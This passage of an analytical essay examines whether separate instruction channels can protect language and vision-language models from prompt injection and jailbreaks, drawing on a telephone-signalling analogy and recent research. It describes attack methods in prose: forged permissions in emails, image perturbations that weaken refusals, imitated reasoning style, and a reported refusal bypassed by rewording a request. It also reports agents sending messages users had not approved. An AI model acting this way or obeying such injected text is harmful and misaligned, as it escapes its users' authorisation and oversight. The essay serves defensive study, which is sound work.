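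Memory protection was a less complete fix than the change in telephone signalling. Once attackers could no longer run their own code from data, they learned to supply data that made a program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. Containing the problem took about three decades and several layers of defence, and programmers are still replacing unsafe code. Similarly, an attacker facing a model with a protected instruction channel might use data to distort how the model carries out a legitimate instruction.

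### From analogy to theorem

None of these precedents shows that language models need the same remedy. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempt a proof. They consider a model that receives a trusted text s from the developer, followed by an untrusted text u from anyone else, including the user, so their definition covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. The model turns both texts into embeddings in the same way and then assigns probabilities to its possible actions. Some of these actions are control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory.

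The property they want is **semantic-faithful control**. Writing C(s, u) for the probabilities that the model gives to its control decisions, they require that

if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds. Its decision is allowed to depend on whether the customer asks for a refund or for opening hours, but not on whether the request is in English or French, or ends in a string of meaningless characters. Pant and colleagues chose this property because a stricter one, which allowed untrusted text no influence at all, would rule out ordinary question answering.

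The proof starts with origin. Suppose a classifier sees an internal representation z and has to judge whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of that representation under each source. The best strategy is always to choose the source that makes z more probable, and this fails whenever the less probable source was the real one. If both sources are equally common, the error rate is

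P = ½ Σ min(p(z), q(z)) = (1 − TV)/2

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With TV = 0.9, P is (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5%, so even the best possible classifier would misidentify the origin of 50 in every 1,000 passages. The error is zero only when TV = 1.

This 5% is an average over ordinary text, but an attacker is not limited to such text. Pant and colleagues therefore add a version in which the attacker chooses the untrusted text to make TV as small as possible. If the attacker imitates the developer perfectly, TV is 0 and the classifier can do no better than chance. Bell likewise could not tell an exact copy of its 2,600 Hz tone from the original.

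Next comes the path from untrusted text to control decisions. The weighted sum in each attention step splits into two parts:

Σ wⱼvⱼ = (sum over trusted positions) + (sum over untrusted positions)

At the position where the model produces its decision, it must give some weight to the untrusted text, or it could not respond to what the user wrote. Untrusted content therefore enters the same calculation that determines whether the model refuses or calls a tool.

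Training could in principle teach the model to handle this content correctly. But people can express one request in endless ways, through paraphrase, translation, formatting or added characters, and training covers only some of them. A model that behaves correctly on those may still fail on others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

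### How much overlap is there?

The theorem depends on trusted and untrusted text overlapping inside the model. This overlap is easy to show for single tokens. Words such as "write" and "help" occur in developers' instructions and in users' messages, and each has the same stored embedding in both. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model) with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

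Pant and colleagues also report that the two frequency distributions overlap by 52% to 55%. This overlap equals 1 − TV for a single token, so the formula gives an error of 26% or 27% for a classifier that uses only one token. A real classifier would use whole passages, which hold much more evidence, and after the first layer a token's representation also reflects its context. They assume that these later representations overlap to some extent but do not prove it.

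Their measurements give the assumption little support. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they measured the distance between the two kinds of text at five layers. It rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the end. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which can't go into the formula because the formula requires total variation. Two groups that lie close together can have a low maximum mean discrepancy even if they never overlap. System prompts and chat messages also differ in subject and style, so part of the distance may come from those differences rather than from origin.

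Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, provide better evidence that models lose track of where text comes from. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal state which source a passage seems to come from. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could not learn to tell sources apart by writing style. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages came from a user. The classifiers' readings also predicted whether prompt injection would succeed. In 1,000 attempts against an agent, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands rated least like user text to 70% for those rated most like it.

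These results are about how models represent the source of a passage, while the formula is about the best possible classifier, which might find the true label elsewhere in the model's state. The results matter more for security, because a recoverable label offers no protection unless the model uses it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict a failure rate, so it is compatible with a model that fails once in ten attempts or once in ten billion. At one point in the proof, Pant and colleagues move from saying that training can't guarantee the right decision on an unseen wording to saying that the property fails there. That doesn't follow, because a model might generalise correctly to every wording even though nobody could establish this by testing examples. The same lack of a guarantee applies to anything that learns from a finite set of examples,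 whether or not it mixes instructions and data in one channel.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from security against prompt injection. It requires exactly equal probabilities across wordings, so a model that refuses a request 99.99% of the time in one wording and 99.98% in another violates it, though the difference is harmless. A model that obeys every stranger's command in every wording satisfies it. Pant and colleagues present the impossibility of perfect prompt-injection prevention as a corollary, but it doesn't strictly follow from this definition. The argument about origin better supports their practical conclusion because it addresses whether a model can tell whose command it is reading.

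The result also depends heavily on its premises, since the theorem covers only models without enforced separation. Pant and colleagues exclude designs with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, designs with fixed blocks on attention between the two, and systems where software outside the model authorises actions. They show that the remaining designs can't offer a guarantee, which is useful to know but leaves open whether the excluded designs work.

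*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches an impossibility result by another route and has a similar gap. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite prompts before a model sees them. Suppose a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. It must then also leave unchanged the prompts on the border between safe and unsafe, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to them. Under further conditions, some prompts beyond the border stay unsafe even after the wrapper processes them. The proof does not apply to blocklists with hard cut-offs, filters on the model's output or human review.

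Pant and colleagues also ran a small behavioural test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, another open model, a financial-services system prompt with strict rules and tried five known types of injection. Both models refused all five, but the attacks changed the length and framing of some answers. Pant and colleagues take this as a sign that untrusted text reaches the relevant part of the calculation. They accept that it does not violate their property, since the models still refused.

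Five refusals are weak evidence of safety. Even if the five attacks were a random sample, a true success rate as high as 45% would produce five refusals in a row about one time in twenty. But the test doesn't demonstrate the theorem's effect either. For evidence of that effect, Pant and colleagues rely on earlier research in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests turned refusals into compliance. Those results directly violate semantic-faithful control and are stronger evidence than anything in the new experiment.

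Finally, a design can escape the theorem and still be insecure. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an escape because it gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer. That makes their origin easier to recover, but the model still attends to the data, and only its training determines whether it acts on the difference. A fixed block on attention would be firmer, but the data would be useless if it could never influence the answer. Pant and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and limits on what a compromised model can do.

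### What carries over to pictures

Pant and colleagues wrote their proof for text, and the step about shared vocabulary does not apply directly to images because visual tokens have no fixed vocabulary. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) compared visual and text tokens where they enter the language model. A simple classifier distinguished them without error in every model and dataset tested. In the formula, this means TV is close to 1 and the error is close to zero. This result is compatible with the finding in *LatentLens* that many visual tokens resemble words in context, since a visual token can be closer to the right word than to any other word and still be recognisably visual.

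But a defender still has to tell one sender from another. If a user and a stranger supply the same photograph, the encoder produces the same visual tokens both times, so the tokens can't be used to tell whether the picture came from a trusted source. A developer could avoid this problem by treating every picture as untrusted, but the model would then ignore a user's own handwritten instructions.

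The attention argument needs no change, because a VLM that gave no weight to visual tokens could not answer questions about a picture. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, measured these weights in PaliGemma-3B, a small open VLM with 18 layers. The average weight on each image position stayed below 0.001 in the early layers and peaked at 0.0013 near the end. This was well below the weight on each text position, but the model had 1,024 image positions. When the researchers suppressed the 20 attention components that gave the most weight to the image, the share of captions judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions stayed at 68%, so the dependence varied with the task, but the drop in caption accuracy shows that information carried by these components affects what the model writes.

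Cross-attention also gives image content a path to the text. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained token-insertion and cross-attention models on the same data. With token insertion, the visual tokens moved closer to language representations as they passed through the layers. With cross-attention, which supplies the image separately at each layer, they stayed distinct from those representations. The text attended to the visual tokens in both designs.

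Cross-attention, which keeps visual tokens out of the main sequence, did much worse in this comparison, particularly at reading text in pictures.Böhle and colleagues had earlier found the two designs nearly equal on most benchmarks. Suharitdamrong and colleagues explain that the separated visual tokens can't attend to one another, so the model has trouble joining up letters that span several patches. Such a model might miss some commands written in pictures, but only because it is worse at reading any text in them.

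There is also evidence that, for some attacks, distance between a model's image and text representations makes it less safe. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) gave a handful of open VLMs 750 harmful prompts, each with a related image. The further apart a model's image and text representations were, the more often it answered harmfully, with a correlation of 0.71. A correlation across so few models can't establish a cause, but Yang and colleagues also retrained models with a penalty on this distance, using no additional safety data, and the rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3%.

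The likely reason is that these models had learned to refuse from text, and that training carried over better to pictures when the models represented them more like text. The prompts were forbidden requests, not prompt injections, so the result does not contradict Schneier. But it means that a designer who makes a model represent pictures less like text, to stop them from acting as instructions, could also weaken the model's refusals.

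## The case that a model cannot ignore what it must read

Schneier uses the telephone network to explain what is wrong with language models, but he does not think its remedy, separate channels for data and commands, is available for them yet. "[W]e can't separate an LLM's data from its commands," he writes, because the data is supposed to affect what the model does, and that is why people use these models. He expects a researcher to find a way eventually.

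He overstates slightly when he describes models as modifying themselves in response to input. In ordinary use a model keeps the same weights whatever picture it receives, and the picture changes only the calculation for that request. But the argument doesn't need the stronger claim, because a VLM whose answers did not depend on the picture would be no use for questions about pictures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about documents that an agent looks up, which have little value unless they influence the answer.

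### Why a telephone network can ignore speech

Speech on a telephone trunk was an opaque payload, meaning content that a system carries without interpreting it. The network only had to deliver the sound of the caller's voice to the listener. If a caller said "disconnect this line and ring Boston", the trunk would transmit the sentence without acting on it. So callers lost nothing when CCIS took the control signals off the trunks.

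Databases have the same advantage, since a database can store a customer's name without understanding it. In SQL, as David C explains, instructions are things the database engine does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries work because they enforce a difference the engine already has. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, and he finds no such difference there. His claim is a little too strong, because designers can mark text by origin and visual tokens are easy to tell from text. But knowing where an input came from doesn't settle what effect it should have, and a picture the user has asked about must have some effect on the answer.

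CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, reached a similar view in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025). The essay starts with the 2,600 Hz tone, covers later cases in which computers treated content as commands, and discusses which of the old remedies would work for LLMs. Separating control from data is hard because both can be ordinary English, and CERT.at has seen no equivalent of a prepared statement (a parameterised query). Filtering looks even less promising, since almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a model.

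CERT.at also describes a chief executive who received a phishing email and forwarded it to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary followed the instructions in the email.

Separate signalling would not have helped that secretary, because it protected exchanges and not the people who used them. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. CCIS had been in service for well over a decade by then, but it could not stop a caller from deceiving the person who answered. A VLM has to understand its input, so it is more like those managers than like an exchange.

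Some tasks are narrow enough to restore the telephone network's advantage. For traffic cameras, Schneier suggests using a specialised vision model that reads number plates instead of a general one. If the model can output only a short string of letters and digits, it cannot carry out a command written on a sign, although altered pixels might still make it misread a plate. For drive-through restaurants, Schneier and Raghavan recommend a model trained only on the language of ordering food, which passes everything else to a manager. Both proposals improve security by giving up the generality for which people choose a VLM.

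### A photographed form

Suppose a user photographs a parking permit application and asks a model for help filling it in. The instructions on the form are to write in block capitals, put the day before the month, and complete section 4 only if the car belongs to someone else.

These directions are data by origin, since the council wrote them, they arrive as pixels, and the user may not have read them. They are also plainly instructions, and the user wants the model to follow them because the council may reject a form that wasn't filled in as directed.

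A filter that deleted every order from the picture would leave the model with only boxes and labels. The model might then fill in section 4 for someone who owns the car, or write 3 April in a way that the council reads as 4 March. The filter would also fail to separate instructions from data cleanly, because a form can phrase the same direction as a statement, such as "Section 4 is for applicants whose car belongs to someone else". Deleting that sentence too would remove facts about the form.

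A less strict rule would let the model read everything but train it never to follow instructions in a picture. It could then recite the directions and leave the user to apply them, which would help less than the user asked. It might also mistake instructions for content. CERT.at mentions people who typed processing instructions into a content field, which the recipients took as text to print on a T-shirt. A model that treated "write N/A if none" purely as content could make a similar mistake.

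Sometimes a user needs the model to pay attention to a command because the command looks suspicious. A model that disregards demands can't help someone who photographs a letter demanding payment and asks whether it is a scam. There is some evidence that training can cause this problem. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two models about 4,300 emails containing injections written by people, and asked for summaries with a warning about anything suspicious. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama with further training against prompt injection. Neither model sent any of the emails that the injections were meant to trigger, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. On this test, the extra training did not make the model safer and made it worse at reporting attacks.

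Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, measured the downside of strict rules more directly. Starting from 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, they removed a necessary piece of information from the user's request and put it somewhere the agent would come across it, such as a comment in a file. They put an unrelated instruction beside it. The agent had to use the missing information and ignore the unrelated instruction, much as someone filling in the parking form should follow the printed directions but not a stray note stuck to the page.

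They then tried six defences against prompt injection. One of them, SIC, uses a language model to remove instructions from whatever the agent reads. With SIC in place, GPT-5.4 mini followed the unrelated instruction 3% of the time instead of 65%. But it completed 1% of the tasks instead of 36%, because SIC had also removed the information it needed.

### Informing an answer and authorising an action

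Schneier is right that data must affect the output, but a defender of separation can reply that data doesn't need to be able to do everything a command can do. The user authorised help with the form by asking for it, so the printed directions only need to tell the model how to do that job properly. If the form also said to email a copy of the applicant's passport somewhere, the model could report the requirement and wait for the user to agree.

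The telephone network already drew this line, since a caller's digits determined which telephone rang while the exchange wrote the control message. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker lets the customer's words decide the order but gives them no authority over the cash. The worker can do this without a second channel by considering who is asking and what the job allows. Schneier and Raghavan say they "honestly don't know" whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune to prompt injection. That is more open than Schneier's position in 2024, although their essay also calls the problem unsolvable.

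OpenAI has made the distinction a policy. Under the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, instructions inside images have no authority unless the user grants it. Users can also give authority to a tool's output without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. On the parking form, the model would use block capitals without comment but check with the user before paying a fee. OpenAI has since revised the document, including on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and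 practice.

Security agencies would limit what a model can do after it has read something. CERT.at would let a model propose a calendar entry based on an email but not delete appointments. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can manipulate them into using privileges they hold. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

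Under this rule, a model that had read the parking form could still explain it, but it could no longer look up the user's registration number in stored records, because whoever printed the form has no right to search them. The user would have to type the number in. That loss seems tolerable, and far smaller than losing the directions, provided that software outside the model enforces the rule.

Mavali and colleagues tested ten agents without defences and scored each by multiplying two rates: how often it completed a task after seeing the necessary information, and how often it ignored an unrelated instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the task 77% of the time and ignored the instruction 94% of the time, for a score of 72%. GPT-5.5 completed the task 85% of the time but ignored the instruction only 27% of the time, for a score of 23%. The other eight agents scored between 9% and 37%. Opus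 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at the original tasks, so general ability does not explain the gap between them. It seems that a model can learn to use instructions selectively, and that most of these models had not.

The distractions behind the 94% were harmless extras that nobody was adapting to get past the model, so the figure doesn't measure security. More relevant distractions worked better. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, ignored 88% of the distractions unrelated to the task but only 50% of those closely related to it. We can also learn little about photographs from the results. Agents followed only 10.8% of the instructions placed in media and other binary files, and Mavali and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't read them.

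Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested something closer to authorisation. In 100 office scenarios, a colleague's message called for both a task the user had approved and an message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clearly stating the limits of an authorisation can evidently make unapproved actions much less frequent, at least when nobody is attacking.

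Learning to resist injected commands is a different skill. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the user asked only for a summary of some emails and did not authorise any reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied anyway about half the time, and SecAlign replied in more than 85% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have targeted only the typical wording of injections, or may have clashed with their system prompt, which let the assistant act when it judged this appropriate.

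### Influence that needs no authority

The distinction protects a model's actions better than its answers. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Limiting the model's actions does not help, because the score is the output the recruiter asked for. The outcome depends on whether the model treats the hidden text as a fact about the CV or as a reason to raise the score, and so far only training determines that.

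Content can also steer an action that the user authorised. If the user says "fill this in and send it off", the agent takes the address from the form, and a forged form can give the wrong one. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, separates attacks that change an agent's actions from those that change only the details or the output. Fixing in advance which actions an agent may take can block some requests unrelated to the task. It helps much less against a false address, which appears where the real one would and is used in the same way.

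Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that the problem is often a factual claim rather than an instruction. They imagine an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the user has told the assistant to pay approved refunds, the user has authorised such payments, but whether this refund qualifies depends on a stranger's claim. An assistant that ignores all such claims will also block refunds that were approved.

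They prove a simple result about this. Suppose that a true claim and a false one look identical to the assistant, and that it pays with probability p when it sees either. Then

chance of paying the false claim + chance of blocking the true one = p + (1 − p) = 1

An assistant that pays 90% of the time blocks only 10% of the genuine refunds, but it also pays 90% of the fraudulent ones. No training can lower the sum of these two error rates. A separate channel for the user's instructions can't either, because the assistant's uncertainty is about whether the refund is genuine, not who gave the order. A photograph of an approval stamp poses the same problem if the forgery is good enough. The result applies only where the assistant can't tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment contains such cases. It wouldn't apply to an assistant that could check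 the department's own records.

Their attack experiment shows where a narrower separation would still be useful. An automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker could revise its emails after each failure and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The successful emails most often contained a forged message from the user giving permission.

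If permission to send could come only through the user's own channel, a forged quotation in an email would carry no authority, however convincing. The user would sometimes have to repeat a genuine approval given by email, but that is a small inconvenience compared with having an assistant that can't use its emails at all. Some mechanism would still have to make the model follow the rule, since models tend to infer who is speaking from the style of a text.

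## The case that separation stops injected commands but not forbidden requests

Suppose a developer could ensure that a model took instructions only from its user and its operator, and that no picture could pass for either. The model would no longer forward anyone's emails because a web page contained an instruction to do so. But a user could still upload a picture of a forbidden request and ask for an answer, because that request does come from the user.

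Telephone companies also have customers like this. Someone who calls a stranger to threaten them dials an ordinary number and pays for the call, and CCIS connects it like any other. Unlike someone with a blue box, this caller uses only the commands available to every subscriber. The harm is in the speech, which the network carries without interpreting. Separate signalling may help afterwards, because it can pass the caller's number to the distant exchange, but it gives the network no basis for refusing the call.

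On this view, many image-borne jailbreaks resemble the threatening call more than the blue box. The user is entitled to give the model instructions, and knowing whom to obey isn't enough to decide which of those instructions the model should refuse.

### Whom to obey and what to refuse

Willison (2024) objected to people using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes definitions under which only prompt injection depends on an application combining trusted and untrusted text.

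Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *SoK*, a classification of prompt injections. In their definition, an injection must override a trusted instruction, so someone who persuades a model with no system prompt to give a forbidden answer has jailbroken it without injecting anything. The definition also covers users who override a developer's instructions. For example, a customer who gets a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. Injections and jailbreaks overlap, but neither category contains the other.

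OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec also separates injected commands from forbidden requests. It groups being misled by instructions hidden in a website with misunderstanding the user, since both lead the model to pursue the wrong goal. It treats harmful requests from users as a separate risk that is particularly difficult to handle, because preventing harm then conflicts directly with serving the user. In the October 2026 version, users still direct the model's work within boundaries set by OpenAI and developers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

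Some researchers classify the attacks differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. This view has some merit, because any forbidden request can also be seen as a conflict of authority. If a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI wants the model to put hard safety boundaries above the request, much as it would put a developer's instruction above a user's.

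Sansoterra and colleagues trained VLMs on this idea. Their training examples paired simple rules, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs, with user requests that either fitted the rule or broke it. None of the requests were harmful. On most of their jailbreak tests, the trained models still complied with fewer harmful requests than the same models given only a safety prompt. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to succeed because the model gives too little weight to a rule, and making the rule's authority clearer would help with those.

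But a ranking only determines which instruction takes priority once the model has recognised a conflict. A short program can check whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it is much harder to check whether a request is dangerous, and people who agree about the ranking can still disagree about that.

This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 temporarily for all its customers. The government believed someone had found a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the government's report. In her account, researchers gave the model code containing security flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. They turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps.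 Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, and Willison agreed that calling it a jailbreak was absurd.

This dispute was about whether fixing flawed code broke Anthropic's safety rules. Nobody doubted that the instruction came from the user or that the rules outranked it. The user typed the request, but a screenshot of the code would have raised the same question. A separate channel would have delivered "fix this code" as a legitimate instruction. Chen and colleagues likewise list misjudged intent among the causes of jailbreaks, and they trace it to the ambiguity of ordinary language.

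Separation would still stop some jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues studied attacks in which a user's message imitates the style of the model's own private reasoning, so that the model treats the user's conclusion as one it has already reached. According to a passage that Willison quotes, rewording these messages to remove the style but keep the meaning reduced average success from 61% to 10%. This kind of jailbreak resembles a blue box, because the user imitates a signal that only another part of the system should produce. If the model could recognise its own reasoning by a channel closed to users, the imitation would fail.

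### Four kinds of picture

We can work out which image-borne attacks separation would stop by assuming a perfect separate channel. The model then takes instructions only from text that its user or operator typed, or from sources they authorize in that text. Images can still inform its answers.

| What the picture contains | Who supplies it | Is there an instruction in it? | What a perfect separate channel would do | Telephone counterpart |
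|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written command to the model | A third party | Yes | Stop the command, unless the user has told the model to follow the picture | A blue box |
| A forbidden request in writing | The user | Yes | Deliver the request once the user types a sentence that refers to it | A threatening call |
| A perturbation that weakens refusal | The user | No | Nothing | None |
| A perturbation that falsifies what the model sees | A third party | No | Nothing, though the user's instructions stay intact | None in the signalling; the nearest is a caller who lies to the person answering |

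In Jain and colleagues' classification by goal, the first kind of picture falls under control and injection, the next two under safety and jailbreaks, and the last under integrity, which covers attacks that make the model's answers wrong.

The blue box is an imperfect match for injected commands. Its user was a telephone customer, while a stranger who plants a command on a web page is not a user of the assistant. But neither has the right to give the command, and both rely on the receiving system not checking, so separation works against both.

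It can also be unclear who supplied a picture. A user may upload a picture from a website with a question, so the user sends it but a stranger wrote the words in it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that defences based on origin usually trust whatever the user sends directly, and that this fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in outside material. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising the rules of several AI developers, put uploaded files and text quoted inside a user's message in the tier with no authority. That protects users who upload a stranger's picture, but users also upload pictures whose instructions they want the model to follow.

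### How a typed sentence gives a picture authority

Suppose a student photographs a textbook page and types "answer question 3". The publisher wrote question 3, and words in a photograph have no authority by default, but the student's typed request makes the printed question the task. This is a legitimate use, and a model that could not take its task from the page could not help the student.

A jailbreak can have the same structure. Sansoterra and colleagues describe attacks that put the harmful request in an image and use an innocuous typed prompt to ask the model to follow it. The instruction channel carries the typed prompt, which is a genuine user instruction and authorizes the model to follow the request in the image. To object, the model has to consider the content of that request.

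A developer could forbid this transfer of authority and require users to type out any task they wanted done. Safety training is commonly strongest for text, so this would improve security by pushing forbidden requests into the form that models are best at refusing. But the student would have to copy out question 3, and someone filling in a form would have to copy out its directions. A user who can't see the page well, or who reads its language poorly, might not be able to copy the text at all.

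Even this strict rule wouldn't be enough, because a picture can make a request dangerous without containing any instruction. If a user types "How do I make this?" with a photograph of a loaf of bread, the model should give a recipe, but if the photograph shows a bomb, it should refuse. The typed sentence states the whole task in both cases, and neither photograph contains any writing. Because the danger depends on the text and the picture together, attackers can also divide a forbidden request between them.

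### Influence without an instruction

Perturbations are less like the telephone case. Jain and colleagues report that changes to an image can alter the model's reasoning and output even when the typed prompt is benign.

This doesn't require the model to read the change as a command. A VLM usually has no separate switch for refusal. Whether it refuses depends on the same calculation that produces the rest of the answer. As a simplification, suppose that the model refuses when some internal score S, computed from the typed text t and the image x, is above a threshold θ. An attacker who wants an answer looks for a small change δ to the image such that

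S(t, x) > θ but S(t, x + δ) < θ

A perturbation works if it lowers the score, even if it has no meaning. Alcohol can make a person less cautious without telling them to do anything, and a perturbation can affect a model in a similar way. A rule to ignore instructions in images doesn't help against such a perturbation, because it contains no instruction.

Damianakis and Psounis classify a command shown in an image by its words, as they would a typed command, but their classification leaves out perturbations that carry no readable instruction.

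The boundary is sometimes less clear inside the model. Jain and colleagues also describe images altered so that their internal representation resembles that of a particular instruction, although a person sees nothing unusual. If the model acts on that representation as a command, the attack belongs with written commands, and perfect separation would stop it. It may be hard to tell from the outside whether the model has done this. A defender who assumed that every perturbation was a hidden command would expect too much from separation.

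In talk-off, a spoken vowel could release a trunk although nobody had meant to send a command, because the receiver detected the vowel as a control tone. CCIS prevented this because no sound could then control the trunk. Channel separation would not block an image perturbation in the same way, because a VLM still has to process the picture. The perturbation can therefore still affect the model's calculation even when pictures can no longer act as commands.

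A separate instruction channel doesn't stop a perturbation that falsifies what the model sees without giving it a command. Suppose a seller alters the photograph of a dented car so that a buyer's assistant perceives an undamaged one. The assistant follows the buyer's instructions and recommends the car. The separate channel protects those instructions, but the false information arrives through the data channel, where information about the car belongs. As with the recruiter's CV scores, restricting the assistant's actions doesn't help either, because the harm comes from the recommendation itself.

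### Keeping pictures out of the decision to refuse

Someone who favours separation could reply that it should also protect the decision to refuse. If a picture could not influence that decision, altering the picture could not weaken it. The attack would then fail when a user types a forbidden request and attaches an altered photograph.

To apply the rule, the developer would have to make refusal a separate decision, because it normally comes out of the same calculation as the answer. A second model, or a second run of the same model, could judge the typed text without receiving the image. Software outside the model would then have to withhold the answer if the judgement was to refuse. Telling a VLM not to let pictures affect its refusals would not be enough, since the perturbation acts on the process that has to follow the instruction.

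If the model judges a request without using the picture, it also can't tell a picture of bread from one of a bomb, so it must refuse "How do I make this?" equally often for both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund assistant had the same trade-off, but here the developer would create it deliberately by hiding information the model already has.

Harmful content in an image must therefore be able to trigger a refusal. Sansoterra and colleagues gave their models a safety prompt that requires them to apply the safety rules to the final meaning of a request, after any decoding, and to treat an instruction recovered from an image like a direct request from the user.

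The instruction suits their jailbreak tests, in which the user supplies the picture, but it would be risky in a browsing assistant because, taken literally, it would give a stranger's command on a web page the same authority as the user's words. OpenAI's rule that images have no authority by default is safer there, although it doesn't by itself require the model to refuse when a picture makes a request harmful. A model needs both rules. It should consider the words in a picture when deciding whether to refuse, but shouldn't treat them as permission to do anything.

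A developer could combine the two by using two checks, one that sees only the typed text and one that sees the text and the image. The system would refuse if either check objected:

refuse if T(t) = 1 or V(t, x) = 1

A picture could then add a reason to refuse but never remove one. If the forbidden request is typed, T catches it whatever the attacker does to the picture. If the request is in the picture, T receives only a harmless sentence, and refusal depends on V, which a perturbation may weaken. An attacker who knew this would move the request into the picture. The rule therefore stops some perturbation attacks by users, but not those in which the picture also carries the request.

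It would also have drawbacks. A gardener who types "How do I kill these?" above a photograph of greenfly on a rose needs the picture to show that the question is innocent. If T refused the question because of its wording, the picture could not reverse the refusal, so T should refuse only requests that no picture could excuse. That makes T a fairly weak check. A stranger might also exploit the one-way rule by planting alarming content on a web page so that an assistant refuses to summarise the page. That would be a nuisance, though usually less harmful than a leaked email or a dangerous answer.

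A system could also check the model's answer. Willison describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which include a check that estimates how harmful the output is as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Instructions for making a bomb look much the same whether the request was typed, photographed or split between text and image. Altered pixels also couldn't directly affect a classifier that read only the answer, though an attacker might still get the model to word its answer in a way that passed.

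An output filter checks what the model is about to provide, regardless of who asked. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists output filtering among the defences against a hostile user, along with refusal training, rate limits and monitoring for abuse. A telephone company's equivalent would be to listen to every call and cut off the threatening ones, which it could do equally well whether its control signals travelled inside or outside the voice channel.

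## Whether a mark of origin holds inside a text model

Nobody has yet built a perfect separate channel. Researchers trying to build one inside a language model start by marking each piece of text with its origin, so that the model can tell instructions from data. Most have tested their marks only on text.

A mark of origin can fail in two ways. An attacker may copy it, as callers copied the 2,600 Hz tone, or the model may follow instructions in the data even when the mark is genuine. Newer methods make the mark very hard to copy, but getting the model to act on it has proved more difficult.

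### Marks written into the text

The weakest mark is a delimiter. The developer puts ordinary characters around the data and asks the model not to obey anything inside them. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which compares published defences, calls this kind of defence "forgeable text", because anyone who can write the data can also write the delimiter.

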